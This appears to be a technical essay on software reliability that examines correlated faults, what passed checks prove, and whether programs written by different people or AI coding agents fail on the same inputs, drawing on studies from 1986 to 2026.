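In both programs, one check of each kind beat two of the same kind. For Program 2, the covariance between the two kinds was negative. One of its faults escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers, while another escaped 81% of the code checkers and 28% of the testers. A negative covariance is easier to get here than between two versions, because checks miss a large share of faults. To do better than independent checks would on Program 2, the testers only had to miss fewer than about half of the faults that tended to escape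 the code checkers. The evidence is thin, because it comes from students and 16 planted faults, and no pair of students worked in sequence on the same program.

Four of the 16 faults involved a rule for turning a train's route into a label that a computer can read. People who checked the code by reading it missed these faults 70% of the time, and people who tested it by running the program missed them 29% of the time. For the other twelve faults, the rates were 33% and 55%. Engineers at real signalling contractors had made mistakes with this rule when they wrote the labels, and again when they checked each other's labels. Anyone checking such a label by reading it has to apply the same rule that its author got wrong.

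The best combination of checks therefore depends on which faults the program contains. If half the faults had involved the labelling rule, two rounds of testing would have done slightly better than one round of testing and one code check. Those faults depend in turn on who wrote the program. Authors correct the mistakes they notice while writing, so most of the faults left in the code are ones they didn't notice. When the same author also writes the check, it is most likely to miss the faults that the code is most likely to contain.

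### What a pass proves

A check may thus catch most of the faults in other people's programs but few in its own author's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty and that correct programs always pass. If the check catches 80% of the faulty programs, it misses 40, so about 5% of the 840 programs that pass are faulty. If it catches only 25%, because the same author wrote both the programs and the check, it misses 150, and about 16% of the 950 that pass are faulty. A developer who knew only the 80% figure, measured on other people's programs, would estimate the risk at less than a third of its true value.

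In general, if *f* is the probability of a fault before the check and *d* is the share of this author's faulty programs that the check catches, then

P(fault, given a pass) = *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *f*).

A passed check multiplies the odds that the program is faulty by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of faults the check catches. The odds here start at 1 to 4. A check that catches 80% of faults divides those odds by five, but one that catches 25% reduces them by only a quarter. The 25% is an illustration, and experiments have since measured what share of faults AI-written tests catch.

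The calculation assumes that correct code always passes, which is false if a test has the wrong expected answer. Passing then multiplies the odds that the code is faulty by the chance that a faulty program passes, divided by the chance that a correct one does. If the two chances are equal, a pass is no evidence of whether the code is correct. The test whose expected answer is that 1900 is a leap year is worse, because only a function that is wrong about 1900 can pass it.

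### Why more tests from the same author stop helping

A developer might hope to make up for a weak check by repeating it. If each set of tests caught 25% of the author's faulty programs independently of the other sets, ten sets would miss only about 6% of them. But suppose that 60% of the faulty programs contain only faults that this author never sees, and that each set catches 62.5% of the rest. One set still catches 25% overall. After *n* sets, the share of faulty programs that have escaped is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375ⁿ, which cannot fall below 60% however large *n* becomes. Starting from the same 20% chance of a fault, passing every set leaves these probabilities:

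| Sets of tests passed | Chance of a fault if misses are independent | Chance of a fault if the author never sees 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 13.0% |

After the third set, further tests from this author add almost nothing. A single check by someone else would lower the 13% to 7% if it caught half of the faults this author never sees. An AI model can write a thousand tests in the time a person needs to write a few, but writing more tests does not change this limit.

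Generating inputs at random removes only part of the limit. A generator will eventually try the year 1900, but if the oracle is based on the author's mistaken belief that every fourth year is a leap year, a million random years will all pass.

### When testing and proof rest on linked assumptions

For critical systems, engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two very different kinds of evidence. A British defence standard suggested using both statistical testing and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked how much the combination adds. They considered how confident an expert should be that a system fails on fewer than one input in a thousand after 4,602 random tests without a failure, after a successful proof, and after both. If the oracle (the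 check that judges each test result) were always right and the expert had no prior opinion about the failure rate, the tests alone would justify 99% confidence.

But the oracle may be wrong, and so may the specification used in the proof. A mistake in the specification also makes a mistake in the oracle more likely, for instance if people took the oracle's expected answers from the specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. They called the remaining probability that the claim is false "doubt".

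In one example, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, but the probability that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The remaining doubt is 0.12 after the proof alone and 0.074 after the tests alone. Multiplying these figures, as if the two kinds of evidence were independent, would give less than 0.01. The correct combined figure is 0.062, so adding the proof removes only about a sixth of the doubt that the tests leave.

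Another example looks much better, with a doubt of 0.12 after either kind of evidence alone and 0.045 after both. Littlewood and Wright again describe the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they list make the association negative, and those probabilities do reproduce their results. The oracle is correct 71% of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time when it is right. It is hard to think of a project where that would be true. If the association is reversed but nothing else changes, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 after both. Most of the apparent benefit of combining the evidence came from assuming that the two mistakes tend not to occur together.

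A long run of passes can even lower confidence. In one case the expert starts out 99.6% sure of the claim, and 17,921 tests without a failure reduce this to 67%. The expert had expected the system to fail about once in 2,500 inputs, which is good enough for the claim but should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. A likely explanation is a broken oracle, the probability of which rises from under 1% to 47%. A broken oracle suggests a wrong specification, and the expert believes systems built to a wrong specification are less reliable.

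Adding a proof to successful tests can also lower confidence. In another case, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%. This expert thought the program was very unlikely to be perfect, and so expected a proof against a correct specification to fail. The proof's success therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong.

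Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search and left open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. The expert in the last case, for example, begins almost certain that the specification is right. The cautious assumptions about wrong oracles and specifications probably also exaggerate the effect. The reversal in the testing case occurs only if the expert has a definite expectation of how often the system should fail. A developer without one has no reason to find an unbroken run of passes suspicious.

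## How well did people check programs that others had written?

The value of a passed check depends on the share of the programmer's faults that it catches. The launch interceptor programs were well suited to measuring that share for human checkers, because they had already run on a million inputs and many of their faults were known. For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) hired 24 computer science graduate students for a week to check eight of the 27 versions, with three students working separately on each.

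The students wrote self-checks, which are extra lines of code that test a condition while the program runs and report an error if the condition fails. A self-check in the leap-year function might report an error if the function ever returns "leap year" for a year that is not divisible by 4. This check would catch many mistakes, but not the missing century rule. The students could write as many self-checks as they liked and put them anywhere. They wrote the first set from the specification alone. Then they received the program, read it for faults, and added more checks.

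The eight programs contained 20 known faults, and the students found 12 of them. They found six just by reading the code. These totals combine three attempts on each program, so a student working alone would usually have found fewer. Thirty-four of the self-checks exposed a fault, and only four of those came from the specification alone. The students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks missed errors they would have caught if placed elsewhere in the program, and others reported errors in correct results.

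The students also found six previously unknown faults, which Knight and Leveson had missed when they compared the outputs of 28 programs, including the gold program, on a million inputs.

### Why voting had missed six faults

Leveson and colleagues attributed this mainly to voting comparing only final outputs, while a self-check can examine intermediate values. In *A Library of Failure Regions*, Shimeall (1991) gave three conditions for a fault to cause a failure: the program must run the faulty code, the faulty code must make some internal value wrong, and the wrong value must affect the output. A self-check in the right place can detect the fault when only the first two conditions are met.

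Shimeall worked out these conditions for the known faults in eight versions of a combat simulation. When two commands to a battalion took effect at the same moment, one version ignored their priorities and carried them out in the order it had stored them. This fault makes the internal state wrong if the commands differ and their priorities call for the opposite order. But the result is wrong only if no other command takes effect at that moment or later, because a later command replaces the mistaken one.

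A fault involving Heron's formula shows how a calculation can go wrong without changing the output. The formula gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides, *a*, *b* and *c*:

area = √(*s*(*s* − *a*)(*s* − *b*)(*s* − *c*)), where *s* = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/2.

The formula is correct, but a computer rounds its numbers, and the result can be badly wrong when the three points lie almost on a line. For example, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (50, 0.1) has a base of 100 and a height of 0.1, so its area is 5. Its sides are 100, 50.0001 and 50.0001. A computer that kept only five significant digits would round the two short sides to 50.000. Then *s* is 100, *s* − *a* is 0, and the computed area is 0. Real computers keep more digits, so their results are this badly wrong only when the points are even closer to a line.

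The launch interceptor programs report only whether the area exceeds a given limit, not the area itself. If the limit is 10, an area of 0 leads to the same answer as an area of 5, so a vote detects nothing. If the limit is 3, the answer is wrong. A self-check that calculates the area from the coordinates of the points would detect the discrepancy in both cases.

These six faults had caused no visible failures in the equivalent of about twenty years of simulated use, so finding them may have done little to improve the programs' reliability in that setting. They could still matter if the mix of inputs changed.

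Engineers can also apply voting to intermediate values, as in the UCLA flight-control study, but then every version has to calculate the same ones. Some of the UCLA programs disagreed because programmers had introduced variables of their own, which the comparisons neither checked nor corrected. Knight and Leveson noted that the UCLA researchers responded by proposing a rule against these "underground" variables. Such a rule would leave the versions even less room to differ.

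### A second program as the check

One of the three students assigned to version 23, participant 23a, rewrote the whole program with a different algorithm and used the new program as his check. Version 23 failed 80 times, and the new program exposed 13 of these failures. In the other 67, both programs were wrong in the same way, so their outputs agreed.

The two programs therefore failed together in 84% of the cases where version 23 failed. For pairs chosen at random from the original 27 versions, the average was about 1.8%, although some pairs failed together as often as this one or more often. This result comes from a single participant, so it cannot show what is typical. Participant 23a may also have picked up ideas from version 23, since the students saw the code in the second stage.

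Whether 13 out of 80 is a poor result depends on how a developer uses the check. If the two programs run side by side in service, 67 wrong answers go undetected. If the developer compares them before release, even one disagreement shows that something is wrong, and 13 give plenty of cases to investigate. But the disagreements might all come from one fault while a second fault causes the 67 shared failures. Fixing the first would then make the programs agree on every input but leave the 67 failures in place.

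Using a different algorithm protects against weaknesses of the original, such as rounding errors in Heron's formula, but much less against a mistaken idea of what the program should calculate. Someone who has forgotten the century rule for leap years could test divisibility by 4 with division, with repeated subtraction or from the last two digits of the year, and all three programs would classify 1900 as a leap year.

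In another case, a student's self-check contained the same mistake as the program it was checking, which someone else had written. The comparison therefore succeeded, and the check did not expose the mistake. This is the situation in the bottom row of the leap-year table.

### Reading the programs in teams

Five years later, *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by So, Lim and colleagues, reported the results of team inspections of four of the same eight programs. The teams used Fagan inspection, a formal group review in which one member paraphrases the code at a steady pace while everyone looks for errors. The volunteers worked in three teams of two, smaller than the method prescribes. Each team inspected all four programs, in which earlier work had identified 16 faults.

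| Team | Members | Known faults found, out of 16 | Correct code reported as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A graduate student and a professional with seven years' experience | 7 | 1 |
| B | Two professionals with four years' experience each | 2 | 0 |
| C | Two graduate students, one with three years in industry | 13 | 2 |

Together the teams found 14 faults, one of them new. Voting among the programs had found 11 of the same 17 faults. The students in the 1990 experiment had also found 11 of the 17, seven of them by reading. Inspection also took fewer working hours per fault than writing self-checks.

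The teams differed widely, which the combined figure does not show. Team C found more than six times as many known faults as the two professionals in team B, and teams that spent more hours did not find significantly more. The team members' ability mattered most, So and colleagues concluded. Three teams are too few to show much about the value of professional experience, but the differences between them mean that a developer who knows only that somebody has reviewed the code can infer very little about how many faults remain.

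The figures also imply that team C found every known fault that either of the other teams found. This could be luck, since it would happen about one time in ten if all faults were equally hard to find. It is also what one would expect if some faults are harder than others for nearly everyone to find.

Team C missed only one fault that another team found, the new one in version 6. To calculate the slope of the line through two points, *a* and *b*, the program should have divided the difference in their *y* coordinates by the difference in their *x* coordinates, but it used the *x* coordinate of a third point, *c*, instead of that of *b*. The mistake was hard to see because this code ran only when the program had already judged the *x* coordinates of *b* and *c* to be equal. But the supplied comparison function ignored small differences, so the slope could be slightly wrong.

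More than 1.1 million random inputs had failed to expose this fault, and the three students who read version 6 in the 1990 experiment had missed it. One of them had nevertheless written a self-check that would have detected it, but none of the inputs produced the rare conditions that trigger the fault. A self-check can detect a fault only if an input triggers it, whereas someone reading the code can find the fault without such an input.

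### Testing and the faults that versions share

Self-checks and voting both depend on the inputs that happen to arrive. A tester can choose inputs deliberately, and might be expected to do better on the obscure faults that defeat a vote. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five methods on the eight combat simulation programs:

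- voting among the versions
- self-checks
- tests based on the specification, with further tests based on the structure of the code
- reading the code piece by piece and working out what each piece does
- automatic analysis of how data moves through the program, without running it

According to So and colleagues, testing and voting found more faults than the other methods, but each method tended to find different kinds of fault. The dissertation behind the study, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, reports that in most cases, only one method found a given fault. It also warns that voting among untested programs may improve reliability too little for systems where reliability matters. These results give little support to Avizienis's hope that voting might replace some of the testing.

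In this study, which Knight and Leveson cited against their critics, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Voting is also worst at handling those faults. So although different methods usually complement each other, testing programs and then having them vote protects less than the number of faults each method finds would suggest.

Knight and Leveson suspected that testers make the same mistakes as programmers, and Shimeall's list of faults shows how this could happen. One version of the combat simulation rejected any storm that moved in the negative *x* direction, although the specification allowed such storms, because its programmer had added an input check that was too strict. A tester who also assumed that storms never move in that direction would not test one that did, or would expect the program to reject it. At least six of the faults in that version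 were restrictions of this kind on inputs or parameters.

A fault may survive testing because the programmers and the tester share a misunderstanding, or because it appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. Several programmers may mishandle that combination for different reasons, and a tester who shares none of their mistaken beliefs can still miss the fault by never trying the right input. Knight and Leveson had no data that would separate these explanations. The difference matters because trying more inputs helps only when the fault depends on a rare combination.

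*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes an experiment in which testing did much better. The experimenters built twenty programs, tested the parts of each one separately, and then put all the programs through an extensive system test. They identified 61 faults, seven of which were similar faults shared between programs. Some of the shared faults were very widespread, but most were trivial, and proper testing exposed them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

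Testing can evidently remove many shared faults, at least when they are simple. The two difficult faults fit Knight and Leveson's explanation well, because a tester can misread an ambiguous sentence as easily as a programmer can.

### Why seeing the code helped

In the 1990 experiment, students wrote 30 of the 34 effective self-checks during the stage in which they could see the code. This is partly because self-checks often refer to the program's own variables, which a student who has only the specification can't know. The code also shows which algorithm the programmer chose, and therefore where errors are likely. For example, a reader who sees Heron's formula and knows its weakness will think to test points that are almost on a line, which a requirement about the area of a triangle doesn't suggest.

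The comparison between the stages was somewhat unfair to checks based on the specification. Every student wrote those checks first, so they understood the problem better by the second stage. The programs were also very reliable before the experiment began. The programmers and acceptance testing had already removed cruder faults, many of which checks based on the specification might have caught.

Even so, these students did not generally accept the code as evidence of what the right answer was. AI models that write tests show the opposite effect, since seeing faulty code tends to make their tests worse at exposing its faults. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. The students knew they were looking for errors in someone else's work and had already worked out from the specification what the program should do. A model given a finished function and asked for tests may not have worked out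 the right answer separately, and so may take it from the function. People might make the same mistake in that position. Leveson and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because all the students studied the specification before they saw the code.

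## Do programs written by different AI models fail on the same inputs?

When a developer asks one AI model for a program and another for a reference implementation, comparing the two is less useful the more failures they share. Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured this overlap in AI-written programs. One used the launch interceptor problem that Knight and Leveson gave to students four decades earlier.

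### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Ron and colleagues combined 23 models with five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode, which ran Qwen and Gemma models. Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, 15 sample inputs with correct outputs, and code for the function that compares numbers. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 passed. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program to test, five produced a program that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer.

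On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 AI-written versions never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student versions. The average failure rate was about 0.04% for the AI versions and 0.07% for the student versions. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 student experiment, so the students may be a weak baseline.

The failures were again not independent. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the students' tenfold excess because the worst version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without that version, about 31 coincident failures would be expected, and the other versions still had 429, or 14 times as many.

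The totals, percentiles and pair counts in the paper are detailed enough to work out which versions failed together. The following pattern reproduces them:

| Number of versions | Inputs on which each version failed |
|---|---|
| 27 | none |
| 16 | the same 419 |
| 1 | those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 2 | the same 10 |
| 1 | about 435, none of them shared |

Eighteen of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. In 1986, no input caused more than 8 of the 27 student-written versions to fail.

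If a developer checks one of the 18 programs against a reference implementation picked at random from the other versions, there is a 36% chance (17 in 47) that the reference has the same 419 failures. Comparing the two on a million inputs would then reveal none of those failures.

### The circle through three points

The 419 shared failures come from two of the program's fifteen conditions, the ninth and the fourteenth. Both depend on whether certain sets of three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the three points and compares its radius with the limit. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points.

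The smallest circle enclosing three points is the circle through all three, unless their triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. Then the smallest enclosing circle has the triangle's longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circle through all three points is larger, and can be far larger if the points are almost in line. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 10, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't.

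Ron and colleagues show a program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal. It first makes a sensible check that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle, but then computes the wrong circle for its second check. The points in the example above pass the first check and fail the second.

The fault is easy to miss in testing because it seldom changes the output. The ninth condition is true if at least one set of three points does not fit, and an input with many points usually contains a set that truly doesn't fit, so the faulty program still gives the right answer. Bishop had described this kind of masking in the student programs. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

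Masking may also explain why the Rust versions failed only on the ninth and fourteenth conditions. The second condition applies the same test to three consecutive points, so a program with one faulty circle routine should sometimes get that condition wrong too. But the second condition covers nearly every set of neighbouring points in the input, whereas the other two require gaps between the points, which can leave very few sets to examine. With fewer sets, another set is less likely to mask the error.

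### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and suggest using shared faults to find ambiguous passages. If they are right, a clearer specification would have prevented most of the coincident failures. But the wording of the circle conditions does not support their explanation.

*Launch Interceptor Program*, a version of the specification on a University of Utah site, is derived from the 1986 paper. Its condition is true if some set of three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle of radius RADIUS1". The word "within" allows a point to lie inside the circle, so a reader has no reason to look for a circle with all three points on its edge. But the programmer still has to work out how to test for containment, and the circle through three points has a well-known formula. The agents that used that formula made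 a geometry mistake, as did the students who forgot that three points are also in line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

None of the eleven Codex versions that entered the experiment had any failures. Codex wrote them from the same document used for the other versions, so the document's wording did not make the mistake unavoidable.

The specification has a weakness in its third and tenth conditions, which concern the angle formed by three points. They are true if the angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is one of the inputs. The Utah version's glossary explains that programmers may measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise, because the result is the same either way. If the angle is α in one direction, it is 2π − α in the other, and α is less than π − ε exactly when 2π − α is greater than π + ε.

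That equivalence fails when numbers have limited precision. Suppose the supplied comparison function uses six significant digits, π − ε is 0.01, and the angle is 0.009999. The function treats these two numbers as different, so the condition is true. Measured the other way, the angle is 6.273186 and the threshold is 6.273185. Both round to 6.27319, so the function treats them as equal and the condition is false. Versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle one way and the reference program the other, so their answers differed on some inputs.

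The circle fault accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, so at most ten come from the angle fault, which a reader could fairly blame on the specification. The other recurring faults that Ron and colleagues describe are mostly plain errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment where the specification asks for the distance to an infinite line. Rewriting the circle conditions to mention the smallest enclosing circle would probably have helped the agents, but only by giving them part of the solution. A developer can't do this for every difficult step without knowing in advance which steps the models will get wrong.

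### What a vote of three removed

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The pattern of failures explains where both numbers come from. A group fails on the 419 inputs if two or three of its members have the circle fault. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 faulty versions, each of which can join any of the 30 others, and 816 ways to choose three faulty ones. That makes 153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 groups. Another 46 groups contain the two versions that share ten failures, without two that have the circle fault. Averaged over all the groups,

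(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is exactly the published average. Subtracting the 5,406 and the 46 from 17,296 also gives the published 11,844 groups without failures. The circle fault is therefore responsible for practically everything that voting left behind.

The average for single versions depends just as heavily on one program. The worst version produced 56% of all the failures, and no other version shared in more than 10,000 of them, so any two other versions could outvote it in those cases. Without that version, the average would be about 173 failures for a single version and 123 for a group of three. Voting would then reduce failures by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.0 in the full set and 19 for the student programs.

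Voting worked very well against mistakes that only one version made, but did little about the circle fault, which many versions shared. A version picked at random has this fault 37.5% of the time, and a vote among three versions gives the same wrong answers 31% of the time. Using five versions lowers this only to 27%. Outside Codex, 18 of 37 versions had the fault, which is close to the half at which voting stops helping. A vote among three of these 37 versions would be wrong on the 419 inputs 47.9% of the time, compared with 48.6% for a single version.

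Choosing any one of the Codex versions would have been safer than taking the average vote, but the developer would have had to know this beforehand. All 48 versions had passed the same 200 tests, and the differences between them appeared only in the million comparisons with a trusted reference program.

### A larger experiment on contest problems

One specification is not enough to show what is typical, particularly when a single fault accounts for nearly all of the overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 contest-style programming problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust under three prompts. The first asked only for a program, the second asked the model to reason step by step first, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The models made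 five attempts at each combination, producing about 200,000 programs.

The researchers started with 1,651 problems and removed those with short solutions, as well as those that were too easy or too hard for most AI-written programs, since these reveal little about shared mistakes. The remaining problems had an average of about 31 tests each, with expected outputs taken from programs written by people. Ten tests per problem used ordinary inputs, and the rest used edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Programs had to pass three basic tests to be included, and 41% did not.

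To find out how much voting helped, Nogueira and colleagues defined redundancy effectiveness. It is the gain that voting actually produced, divided by the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently:

redundancy effectiveness = (*R*<sub>vote</sub> − *R*<sub>single</sub>) / (*R*<sub>independent</sub> − *R*<sub>single</sub>).

Here *R* is reliability, the proportion of cases in which a program, or a group of programs that vote, passes every test for a problem. A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and a value of 0 means that voting did not improve it.

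For example, suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None passes every test, so *R*<sub>single</sub> is 0. If failures were independent, each program would pass any given test with probability 0.9, and at least two of the three would pass it with probability 0.972. The vote would then pass all twenty tests with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57. If the three programs fail the same two tests, the vote fails them too, so it gains nothing. If no two programs fail the same test, the vote passes all twenty and does better than the predicted 0.57. Because individual groups can give such extreme results, the study adds up the gains over many groups before dividing.

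Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. This was less than half the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and the share was almost the same for groups of three (a redundancy effectiveness of 0.43) and groups of five (0.44).

The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, since only about 68% of the programs that met the entrance requirement passed every test. Averaging over problems instead of programs may explain part of the gap. The comparisons between kinds of groups are probably more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

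The benchmark of independence is also very strict. It treats every test as equally difficult for a given program, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together. Human programmers would probably have fallen short of an effectiveness of 1 too. None took part in this comparison, so the figure of 0.43 does not show that AI models do worse than people.

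### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A developer who wants versions with different faults can change the model, the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues compared groups whose members all had one of these in common with groups that mixed at least two models, languages or prompts:

| What the group has in common or mixes | In common, 3 versions | Mixed, 3 versions | In common, 5 versions | Mixed, 5 versions |
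|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language or prompt. All twelve models were more effective in groups of three with other models than in groups with more of their own programs. Groups written by one model could still mix languages and prompts, so asking the same model for Python, Rust and unconventional versions is a poor substitute for asking a second model. Asking for an unconventional solution had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

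Programs by the same model also had more similar code. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that combines wording, structure and data flow, two C++ programs scored 0.76 on average when the same model wrote both, and 0.55 when different models did. But programs by different models differed mainly in the surface of the code and less in the structure of the computation, so two programs that look very different may still fail on the same inputs.

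Mixing models helped most when the models had complementary weaknesses. The best such pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose effectiveness was 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Weaker models tended to fail in similar ways. Groups of five programs by Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen model did worse than their average member.

No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. Weaker programs can outvote a strong one when they share a mistake that it avoids. The Codex versions of the launch interceptor program show the same problem, and in both studies the researchers needed reliable expected answers to identify the best model.

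In the launch interceptor data, changing the agent or the language also did little to reduce shared failures, although the comparison rests mostly on one fault. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different agents. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. The circle fault is a mistake about geometry, so it can occur in any language. The 18 versions that had it included eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python.

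### Edge cases and causes

Nogueira and colleagues also scored how much the failures of each pair of programs overlapped. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, they would share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average if they failed independently. The score is the number of shared failures above that average, divided by the standard deviation of the shared-failure count. The mean score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The overlap was statistically significant for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

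The scores exaggerate this difference because they grow with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests. This maximum is 3.0 for ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the average number of edge cases, 20.6. The observed averages are roughly 68% of the maximum for ordinary tests and 77% for edge cases, so failures coincided modestly more on edge cases. Developers also most need checks to work on edge cases, since programs that pass ordinary tests tend to have their remaining faults there.

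Whether the same model wrote both programs mattered more on edge cases. The gap in scores between same-model and different-model pairs was 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. For GPT-OSS it was 1.47. Even allowing for the larger number of tests, a second attempt by the same strong model seems an especially poor check on difficult inputs.

The researchers then read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Slightly different versions of that shortcut failed on different tests.

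In another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step as many times as the input specified instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models never made this mistake. Stronger models may share fewer failures with other models partly because they avoid such simple mistakes. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

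### Pairs of programs by people and AI models

A third study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), compared AI-written programs with thousands of human solutions to three contest problems, submitted before AI models were in common use. Fourteen models wrote solutions to the same problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers then paired programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. This is close to comparing code with a reference implementation.

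One of the problems involves a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, the program must find the longest such sequence among all starting values between them. The tests paired every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50. About 43% of the human-written programs failed on each of 3,725 of these 5,000 inputs, while programs from the commercial AI models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time. For the smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, 3,725 inputs were also difficult.

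The paper doesn't identify the fault behind this, but the count matches the 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs in which the first number is larger than the second. Many programmers, and many of the smaller models, probably wrote their programs on the assumption that the smaller number always comes first. A check written on the same assumption would miss this fault, much as a check that also left out the century rule would miss that fault.

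The improvement from pairing is the failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. For single programs with a failure rate of *p*, independence would give an improvement of 1/*p*. Almeida and colleagues calculated it at several levels of reliability by removing the worst programs step by step. Two of their results show how far pairs fell short of independence:

| Problem and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
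|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factorial divisibility, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

A human program and an AI program made the best pair in both cases, and in almost all the others. In some cases, the two failed together less often than expected by chance. This is surprising because AI models learn from human code, but it fits the finding that people and the better models had trouble with different inputs.

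The very large improvements appear only after most of the faulty programs have been filtered out. The researchers warn that a few remaining faults then determine the result. In one such case, pairing human programs with programs by the smaller models gave a 2.9-million-fold improvement because the two groups hardly ever failed on the same inputs. However, the human programs accounted for almost all of the pairs' reliability. Before filtering, pairing human and AI programs reduced failures by a factor of about 2 to 15, depending on the problem.

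Changing the programming language appeared much more effective here than in the other two studies. On the sequence problem, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program gave an improvement of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for a pair drawn from all the AI-written programs. The improvement for the C++ and Java pair is more than twice what independence predicts, so their failures were negatively correlated at that failure rate.

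Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Nogueira and colleagues averaged over 224 problems without selecting the most reliable programs, so a few lucky combinations could not affect their result much. The kind of fault may also matter. A second language can help when a fault depends on the language, such as a number too large for its variable's type, but it should help much less when the fault comes from misunderstanding the task. Three problems are too few to show how often real projects would see the larger benefit.

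The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 made AI programs fail together less often on two of the problems, but cut the number of usable programs for the factorial problem from 3,723 to 1,964. The higher temperature had no effect on how often a human program and an AI program failed together.

### Useful redundancy or misplaced confidence?

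Ron and colleagues consider N-version programming with coding agents practical and useful. In their experiment, voting protected the system from more than 10,000 failures of the worst program without anyone needing to know which one it was.

Martyn Thomas (2026) was more cautious in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers about a week before that study appeared. He recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people with similar training make similar mistakes, and suggested that AI models might have the same weakness. He wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications that need high dependability.

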